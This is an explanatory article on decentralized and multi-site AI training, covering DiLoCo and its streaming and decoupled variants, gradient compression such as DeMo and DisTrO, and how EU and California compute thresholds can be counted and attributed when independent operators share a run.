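# Decentralized and federated AI training, and who answers for the compute

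## Why large models were trained in one place, and how laws count their compute

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers that belong to many independent operators and exchange their results over the internet. Developers of large models have mostly instead put their chips in one building, connected them with specialized networking equipment and run the whole job themselves. Laws on advanced AI developed around that practice. In the European Union and in California, the duties attached to a model depend partly on how much computation was used to train it. A company that runs its own cluster can calculate that figure, but when the chips belong to many independent operators, the figure is harder to establish and harder to attribute to anyone.

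### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed design. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps. In each step the computer takes a batch of text, cut into word fragments known as tokens, and runs it through the model, which assigns probabilities to what comes next at every position. A formula, the loss, turns the model's errors into one number. The computer then works backward through the model and calculates, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and it has as many entries as the model has parameters. The step ends with an update that moves each parameter a little way against its slope:

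new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far the model's weights move in each training cycle. A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

One chip would need far too long for this, so developers divide the batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes data parallelism as training several copies of the model at the same time, each on its own share of the data, and then synchronizing them. Each full copy is called a replica. Suppose two replicas both hold some parameter at 5.0. The first finds a slope of 2 on its half of the batch, and the second finds a slope of 4 on the other half. They exchange these numbers and average them to get 3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 both move the parameter to 4.7. A single machine working through the whole batch would also reach 4.7, because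 the slope of an average loss is the average of the slopes.

This exactness depends on the exchange at every step. Without that exchange, the first replica in the example goes to 4.8 and the other to 4.6, and from then on each calculates slopes for a different model. Newer methods, such as DiLoCo from 2023, allow some of this drift so that replicas exchange far less data.

### The cost of the exchange

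The traffic is the problem, because the gradient is as big as the model. An example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how big. It takes a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, and imagines plain data parallelism over home internet connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. Each gradient entry takes 32 bits, and the data has to travel both up and down:

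- 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates
- 2 × 671 billion entries × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update
- 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

That is only the time spent sending data. Completing 235,000 exchanges in about a month would require each one to finish in roughly ten seconds, which takes a link of over 4 trillion bits per second, some 70,000 times faster than the home connection. This is why GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) have traditionally sat within a single cluster, on what Kryś and colleagues describe as a very high-bandwidth network of specialized equipment. Epoch AI also calculates that if every exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the 60-megabit connections could handle a model of about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

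The 5,000-year figure is a baseline rather than a forecast, because nobody proposes to train a large model this way. Engineers can cut the total by exchanging less often, using fewer bits for each entry, or sending only some of the entries.

### Counting the work

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. For example, an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

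For most language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips at all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations, and the backward pass costs twice as much, another 4. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or four and a half days on one A100 at top speed. (Real training runs well below top speed; half is a common assumption.)

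The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a small part of its network, so putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would overstate its compute several times over. The replicas would still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion parameters.

The formula does not depend on where the machines are or who owns them. Whoever chooses the model's size and the amount of data knows C, at least roughly, before training starts.

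### The thresholds

The lowest of the legal thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The next threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself and remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

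In the United States, the compute threshold has been 10^26. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo and colleagues). California then adopted the same number in a statute, SB 53, effective 1 January 2026 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Training compute | Rule | What crossing the line triggers | Equivalent in A100s running for a year at top speed |
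|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | about 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk: notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | about 1,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | A transparency report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a published framework for catastrophic risk | about 10,000 |
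| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | Notice to the federal government, reports on the security of the model's parameters and on the results of safety tests | about 10,000 |

These thresholds are not equally firm. The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only an "indicative criterion", and the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose, as in the Commission's example of one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission picked 10^23 because that is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data. The formula above gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, for one of its anonymous reference models, which has 3.8 billion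 parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, at least 201 models were already over the threshold, and another 126 possibly were, according to an Epoch AI count cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption at 10^25 with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. California's 10^26 threshold is part of a definition, so a developer can't rebut it in the same way.

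### Why legislators picked compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that. The recital behind the EU threshold, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

Heim and Koessler give more reasons for basing a regulatory threshold on training compute. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Training compute is easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small developers. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, whereas regulators cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

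EU practice relies heavily on that last advantage. The European Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. The reason given in the Act is that training takes planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. This reasoning suits a company that has booked a cluster for three months. It fits less well where operators join and leave during the run and nobody has allocated compute upfront, although someone in such a network has usually still chosen N and D.

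Compute has known weaknesses as a stand-in. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For these reasons, they want regulators to use thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, and closer tests to decide what a developer must do. That seems right to the extent that the filter catches the models it should. But someone must still be able to report how much compute was used, and proponents of compute thresholds mostly assume that someone can.

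### Parties and places

Whether there is such a person depends less on where the machines are than on whose they are. Kryś and colleagues separate the two in a grid, with one example for each arrangement that exists:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized training (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralized training (INTELLECT-1) |

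Single companies spread training across several sites because they need more electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. That much power is hard to find at one site. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Neither company has published the distances between its sites. "Multi-site training" is a clearer name for this practice. It changes little for the legal compute thresholds, since the company that runs all the sites can add up their compute.

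INTELLECT-1, by contrast, is a 10-billion-parameter model whose training was organized by a startup, Prime Intellect, on GPUs that contributors supplied from several continents over ordinary internet connections. The term "decentralized training" is more useful if it covers any training on compute from many independent operators, with or without a coordinator, and if how much the coordinator controls is treated as a separate question. Kryś and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as training with no central coordinating entity, but they concede that no training protocol had fully achieved that by mid-2025, so their definition, taken strictly, would exclude every protocol that existed then.

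Federated training is defined by how it handles data, so it does not have a box of its own. Each participant keeps its own data and shares only updates to the model. A group of hospitals might train a model together without any patient record leaving the hospital that holds it. Decentralized training need not work this way, since a coordinator can send each operator part of a public data set.

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" for different arrangements, so readers have to check which one is meant. "Distributed" used to mean only that a run used more than one GPU, which is now true of every large model. Kryś and colleagues observe that many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and Epoch AI applies "decentralized" both to volunteers on home connections and to one company splitting a 10-gigawatt run among ten of its own sites. A claim that decentralized training has reached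 the frontier could therefore be true of the company without being true of the volunteers.

The bottom row of the grid is the hard case for the law, because the thresholds set how much computation counts but not whose total it is when many parties compute. Suppose 100 operators equally share a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP. Each performs about 10^23 and may see only that share of the work. The EU threshold applies to the model, so this model exceeds it, but someone has to know that and notify the Commission. California's definition applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train the model. If a thousand operators equally share a run of that size, none comes close to that total alone. The startup that chose the design may have used all of the computation through other people's machines, the operators may have used it jointly, or nobody may have used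 it in the sense the statute requires.

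## How DiLoCo trains with rare synchronization

Independent operators can share a training run over the internet if their machines exchange results rarely enough. The best-known method for this is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in November 2023. Each replica of the model trains alone for hundreds of steps before it shares anything. The replicas drift apart as they train, and much of the later research deals with the harm this does to training.

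### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The basic idea is decades old. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter a little against its slope. In local SGD, every machine takes several such steps on its own copy of the model, and then all the machines replace their copies with the average. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) list four names for this algorithm from papers published between 1993 and 2018.

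One of those names is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train models on mobile phones while each phone kept its own data. In a 2021 extension by Sashank Reddi and colleagues, the coordinator measures how far the copies moved on average, treats that movement as if it were a gradient, and feeds it to a second optimizer instead of simply adopting the average of the copies. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates; SGD is the simplest one. Training then has two levels, with inner steps on each machine and an outer step for the shared model.

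Earlier research gave little reason to expect this to work for large models with long gaps between exchanges. Most researchers had synchronized at least every 20 steps, and in a 2021 study of image recognition, Jose Javier Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD had problems at scale. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) kept the two levels but chose different optimizers for them and raised the number of inner steps to 500.

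### One round, step by step

A run starts from a set of shared parameters, θ, which can be random numbers or a partly trained model. M replicas then repeat the following round:

1. Each replica copies the shared parameters: θₘ = θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps with an optimizer called AdamW, on its own share of the data. It sends nothing during this time.
3. Each replica subtracts where it ended from where it started. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
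4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) ÷ M.
5. An outer step with Nesterov momentum updates the shared parameters:

new v = 0.9 × old v + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new v)

Here v is a running record of earlier movement, which starts at zero. The 0.7 is the outer learning rate, and the 0.9 sets how slowly old movement fades. Douillard and colleagues settled on both values.

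AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, tracks the recent average of each parameter's slope and the typical size of that slope. It divides the average by the typical size, so that parameters with small and large slopes move at a similar pace. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which keeps the values from growing too large. Each replica keeps its AdamW records from round to round and doesn't share them. Sending both records for every parameter would triple the traffic.

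Nesterov momentum speeds up movement that continues from round to round and dampens movement that reverses. Suppose two replicas start with a parameter at 5.0, and their inner steps take it to 4.2 in one and 4.6 in the other. The pseudo-gradients are 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 4.4, but the outer step above takes it to about 4.2. If the replicas move by another 0.6 on average in the next round, the outer step is 1.14, nearly double their average movement. If they move back by 0.6 instead, the outer step moves back only 0.46.

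Plain averaging is a special case of this scheme, with SGD as the outer optimizer and a learning rate of 1. When Douillard and colleagues used SGD for the outer step, the model learned poorly. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also did badly as the outer optimizer and was unstable. They speculate that Nesterov's correction helps because each pseudo-gradient covers hundreds of steps. Charles and colleagues point out that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the outer step is mostly experimental.

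The algorithm does not require a central machine. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that the replicas can send their pseudo-gradients to a server or directly to one another, in which case each replica performs the same outer step. Either way, someone has to fix M, H, the batch size and the number of rounds, and the product of these four numbers is the total number of training tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D therefore still works, provided that D includes every replica's tokens.

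### What rare synchronization saves

Take a model with one billion parameters at 32 bits each. A full set of pseudo-gradients is 4 gigabytes, or 32 billion bits, and takes 320 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If an inner step takes 10 seconds and the replicas wait during the exchange, the share of time they spend computing is:

- H = 1: 10 ÷ (10 + 320) ≈ 3%
- H = 500: 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 320) ≈ 94%

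This counts only one direction. If each replica has to finish uploading before it downloads the average, the shares fall to 1.5% and 89%.

Synchronizing less often is not enough to make training very large models over home connections practical. For DeepSeek-V3, synchronizing 500 times less often would cut the time spent sending data from 5,000 years to 10. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that a model of that size would need in order to spend half its training time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 1.7, which is still about 28 times the speed of a 60-megabit home connection. Operators would also have to compress what they send.

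Each replica also needs about two-thirds more GPU memory than in ordinary data parallelism, because it stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum as well as its own parameters and AdamW state. The operator can avoid this by moving the extra data off the GPU.

### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. In their main test, they first trained the 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas of it then trained for 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500 steps. To make the task harder, they sorted the text by topic so that each replica saw a different kind of text.

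The DiLoCo paper compares the results by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time, ignoring communication | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
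| Data parallelism with a batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

In the paper's headline result, DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same compute and 500 times fewer exchanges. This is a good result, but the comparison may favor DiLoCo. The researchers tuned the outer settings and left the inner ones unchanged, so the large-batch baseline may not have had its best learning rate. The model in the bottom row, which also used eight times the compute but ran its steps one after another, did better than DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo saves time but uses some extra compute and data.

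Several variations tested how fragile the method was:

- **Less frequent exchange.** Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50, for a twentieth of the communication.
- **Random start.** Skipping the 24,000 ordinary steps made perplexity about 0.1 worse.
- **Sorted or shuffled text.** Replicas with shuffled text learned faster early on, but the final results were about equal.
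- **Lost updates.** When each replica had a 50% chance of failing to share its update in any round, perplexity rose by 2.1%.
- **Changing numbers of replicas.** Runs that went from four replicas to eight halfway through ended about as well as runs that went from eight to four. Total compute mattered much more than when it was available.

These last two results matter most for a network of independent operators, whose machines drop out and come back.

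Adding replicas soon stopped improving perplexity, which was 15.02 with 8 replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Every replica trained on its own data for the full number of steps, so the run with 64 replicas used eight times the compute of the run with 8 but lowered perplexity by only 0.06.

The main experiment used about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND formula, roughly 1/400 of the lowest threshold in the EU guidelines. DiLoCo's inventors stressed that it was an open question whether the method would work on larger models.

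### Larger models

Charles and colleagues, also at Google, studied that question in March 2025. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. They ran the same search for ordinary data parallelism, which makes the comparison fairer than the 2023 one. They then fitted formulas to the results and used the formulas to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with at most 4 replicas.

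They also kept the total amount of data fixed, at 20 tokens per parameter. Eight replicas therefore split the work of one run, each with an eighth of the batch, whereas in the 2023 experiment each extra replica had added work of its own. The table gives the final loss with data parallelism and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it, with H = 30:

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
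|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

In the M = 1 column, DiLoCo with a single replica did better than ordinary training at every size. The only difference is the outer momentum step, so that step is useful even without splitting the run. Comparing a split run with data parallelism therefore understates how much splitting raises the loss. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with eight replicas was 1.1% above data parallelism but 1.5% above DiLoCo with one replica.

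One formula summarizes the dependence of the loss L on the number of parameters N and the number of replicas M:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Doubling the parameters (and with them the data) lowers the loss by about 6.6%. Doubling the replicas raises it by about 0.8%.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The table supports this in every column up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence is weaker beyond that. They also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and the four-replica curve crosses the data-parallel curve at around 4 billion parameters. In the actual runs, however, the gap with four replicas stayed at about 0.3% at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion. The curves are nearly parallel, so a small error in either one shifts the crossing point a lot, and the two largest models used predicted settings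 rather than tuned ones. Still, these results don't justify counting on the penalty to vanish as models grow.

A separate set of runs varied H, the number of training steps between synchronizations, from 1 to 300. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst loss, probably because the outer momentum then acts on single noisy steps. From H = 5 upward, the loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly in larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on H and on M, the number of model replicas, but barely on model size, so developers can find it with less compute by using a small model.

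The largest of these runs used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, still about an eighth of the lowest EU threshold.

### The price of more replicas

With a fixed amount of data, each additional replica means that more of the work happens in parallel and less in sequence. Replicas that start from the same point can't build on what the others learn until the round ends. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles to each other, which helps to explain the loss. When eight replicas make equally long movements in unrelated directions, most of what each one did cancels out, and the average movement is only about a third as long as each of them (1 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.35).

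A higher outer learning rate can make up for the lost length, and the best rate rises with the number of replicas. The 2026 team instead averaged the updates' lengths and directions separately, then multiplied the two averages. This made no consistent difference with 8 replicas but improved results a lot with 16, so some of the penalty for using more replicas comes from how the updates are merged.

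Epoch AI calculates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from 1 to 8 replicas lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The joint formula gives a similar figure. To reach the same loss with eight replicas, the model has to be 1.28 times as large, and since the data grows in proportion to the model, compute rises by a factor of 1.28², or about 1.6.

Epoch AI then extends this to 10,000 replicas and gets a factor of 6, in what it calls a naive calculation. It assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas adds another factor of 1.5. Getting from 1 to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6. The joint formula would give almost 9.

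Neither number is very reliable. Ten thousand replicas is 1,250 times the most that Charles and colleagues tested, and 2,500 times the most they tested on models above 2.4 billion parameters. One reason to expect worse results is that each replica would get a very small share of the batch. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, split 10,000 ways, would leave each replica 6,300 tokens per step, and Douillard and colleagues warned that replicas become unstable when their batches are too small. A larger total batch would help, but by the fitted formula, the best batch size grows only about 11-fold when the number of replicas grows 1,250-fold.

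There are also reasons to expect a smaller penalty. The penalty for eight replicas shrank from 3.9% to 1.1% as models grew, and better merging may reduce it further. More importantly, a run with 10,000 machines can have far fewer replicas, because an operator with a hundred well-connected GPUs can run them as one. A run with 50 such operators would have 50 replicas, which is much closer to the tested range. The penalty would be largest for a network of individual volunteers, each with a full copy of the model.

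The penalty also affects what a compute threshold measures. If a decentralized run needs six times the compute to match a centralized one, a decentralized model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but be about as capable as a centralized model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent but not the size of each transfer. In the one-billion-parameter example, the connection would sit idle for 83 minutes, then run at full capacity for more than five minutes while the GPUs wait. Douillard and colleagues addressed this in January 2025 with three changes.

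Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes them in turn. Replicas still exchange each fragment every H inner steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times. They keep training while a fragment is in transit, and when the averaged version arrives, each replica blends it with its own current version. The replicas also send each number using only 4 bits.

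In the same example, eight fragments would be half a gigabyte each. One would be sent about every 62 steps, taking 40 seconds at 100 megabits per second, even without compression. This is as long as four inner steps, and the GPUs would never have to stop. Merging a somewhat outdated fragment does little harm. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 inner steps changed the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend a delay of at most 5 steps.

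Their main comparison used a model with one billion parameters, trained on up to 250 billion tokens with H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45. On a test of commonsense reasoning, Streaming DiLoCo scored 54.2% and data parallelism 53.9%. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo 11, about 400 times less. Rare synchronization accounts for a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits accounts for the rest. The researchers estimate that a link of 1 gigabit per second would lengthen the run from under 7 hours to about 9 with Streaming DiLoCo, and to 1,097 with data parallelism.

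These results come from two replicas, the easiest case for DiLoCo. The researchers say the most pressing open problem is scaling to more replicas on the same amount of data.

### Failed and mismatched machines

In all these versions, replicas still keep pace with each other, so if one stalls, the others end up waiting for it. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that dependence.

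Each replica trains at its own speed and reports to a central program, the syncer, how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits only for a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time before the update must go out, it waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more replicas can join. The syncer then averages the fragments it has, giving more weight to replicas that processed more tokens, and sends out the result. A replica that was offline catches up when it returns.

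The Decoupled DiLoCo team trained models on thousands of chips while simulating the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, which means a failure about every 26 seconds in a cluster that size. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a form of data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips but has to pause and reorganize after each failure. The models, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, performed about equally well. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 69.7 for data parallelism, and 58.6 on image tasks, against 59.4.

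For mixed hardware, the team combined two types of Google's AI chips in one run, in which the slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and then added further random differences in speed:

| What the syncer waits for | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Any 1 replica | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Any 1 replica, plus the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

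Not waiting at all kept every chip busy but produced a clearly worse model, because most updates came from a single replica. The grace window recovered nearly all of the quality without adding any time.

The team also let extra replicas join and leave during training, as they would if a company used spare capacity at night. When up to 12 replicas joined the 4 permanent ones for part of the run, training took 38% less time with the same total compute and no visible loss of quality.

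One company owned every chip in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, no replica sent false results, and the syncer ran on reliable machines, so the experiments did not reproduce the conditions of a volunteer network. The system also synchronized each fragment every 24 steps, far more often than home connections would allow for a large model. For now, Decoupled DiLoCo is better evidence about multi-site training than about decentralized training. In either setting, a syncer that receives token counts from every replica would give whoever runs it most of what they need to calculate the run's compute. With independent operators, that figure would only be as accurate as the counts they reported.

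### Fine-tuning after DiLoCo

Similar training loss doesn't guarantee that two models will be equally useful. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot with about 550 million parameters from start to finish, once conventionally and once with DiLoCo on eight GPUs. After fine-tuning on conversations and exercises, the conventionally trained model scored 33% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The DiLoCo model scored 25%, no better than guessing. Switching back to conventional training for the later stages did not help. The researchers suspect that the replicas' internal representations diverge during the inner steps and that averaging them does lasting damage.

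A simpler explanation is that the run may have been poorly tuned. Their DiLoCo model was already behind by 0.15 to 0.20 in loss before fine-tuning. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 at the same size with the same number of replicas, though with different data and more frequent synchronization.

The Decoupled DiLoCo team take a similar view, and their own 5-billion-parameter models did not collapse. After identical fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary one on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4), higher on grade-school math (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on programming. A second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored 28.7 in math, so single runs can differ by several points. These results are enough to doubt that DiLoCo inevitably spoils a model for fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence about longer gaps between exchanges.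 Acker and colleagues synchronized every 100 steps in the first stage of training, about a quarter as often as the Google team, and an internet run may have to wait even longer.

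## How updates are compressed and models split across machines

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still carries one number for every parameter, and every replica has to hold the whole model. Compression makes the exchanges smaller. Splitting the model into stages lets operators join with much less memory, but their machines then have to communicate constantly.

### Fewer bits and fewer entries

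Quantization means writing each number with fewer bits. Two bits can distinguish only four values, so the sender sorts its numbers into four ranges and sends which range each number falls in, along with each range's average. If the numbers between 0.5 and 1 average 0.7, the receiver reads 0.62 as 0.7. Such coarse rounding can be harmless. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.70 with 2-bit updates, the same as with 32-bit updates, but the loss was 4.79 with 1-bit updates.

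Sparsification means sending only some of an update's entries, usually the k entries farthest from zero (top-k). When Sarfi and colleagues sent a random 3% of the entries instead, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98. The sender must also transmit each entry's position. In a chunk of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits, six times as much as a 2-bit value, though Sarfi and colleagues compress this to 6.6 bits when they send 128 entries per chunk. An update for a model with one billion parameters then takes up about 35 megabytes instead of 4 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, the upload takes 3 seconds instead of 320.

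Top-k alone has a flaw: a parameter with steady but modest updates might never get its turn. Error feedback fixes this by storing whatever the sender left out and adding it to the next update. Frank Seide and colleagues used it in 2014 to train speech recognition models with 1-bit gradients. Suppose an operator's pseudo-gradient is 0.6 for parameter A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C in every round, and the operator may send only one entry:

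| Round | Store plus new pseudo-gradient (A, B, C) | Sent | Left in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | A: 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 | B: 0.8 | 0.6, 0, 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | A: 1.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | B: 0.8 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |

Without the store, the operator would send A every time, and B would never change. With it, B has received its full 1.6 after four rounds, and C receives an update within ten. But the store also delays updates, so some of what arrives in round 4 reflects the model as it was in round 3. Some methods therefore shrink the store a little each round.

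### DeMo and DisTrO

In August 2024, the startup Nous Research announced a family of optimizers called DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), without disclosing how they worked. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes one comparison with ordinary AdamW training, in which a model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained on 105 billion tokens using 32 GPUs. DisTrO cut the data each GPU received per step from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, a factor of 857, and reached a final loss of 2.373, against 2.449 for AdamW.

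Their other claims went well beyond the reduction measured in this run, which was just under three orders of magnitude. They wrote that preliminary tests pointed to reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training (the main training run on raw text) and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning. The 10,000 figure soon circulated as a claim about pre-training, for instance in VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. The report's abstract gives the reduction as "four to five orders of magnitude", while the description of Nous's code repository, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, gives it as three to four.

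Even the factor of 857 depends on a baseline well above normal traffic. That baseline, 74.4 gigabytes, is what each GPU would receive if the 31 others each sent it their full 16-bit gradient, which is 2.4 gigabytes for this model. Clusters normally pass partial sums around a ring instead, so each GPU receives only about 4.7 gigabytes. With DisTrO, each GPU received about 54 times less than that. The factor of 857 does hold for uploads through a central server, where each GPU would send 2.8 megabytes instead of 2.4 gigabytes.

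Nous published a method in December 2024 under the name DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), which its repository calls the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO". In ordinary data parallelism, every worker (here, one GPU with its own replica) applies the same averaged gradient, so the workers' momentum records are identical. DeMo lets them differ. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe each step as follows:

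1. Each worker calculates a gradient on its own data and adds it to its own momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into chunks of 64 × 64 entries and rewrites each chunk as a mix of 4,096 wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG images.
3. It sends the k strongest patterns from each chunk and subtracts them from its momentum. What remains is the error-feedback store, which therefore needs no extra memory.
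4. The workers add up everyone's patterns and turn them back into ordinary entries. In the usual version they keep only the signs, so that every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

The workers all apply the same update, so their copies of the model don't drift apart as DiLoCo's do, but they have to exchange data at every step. Subtracting the patterns already sent is essential because otherwise the same patterns would stay strongest and the workers would keep sending them.

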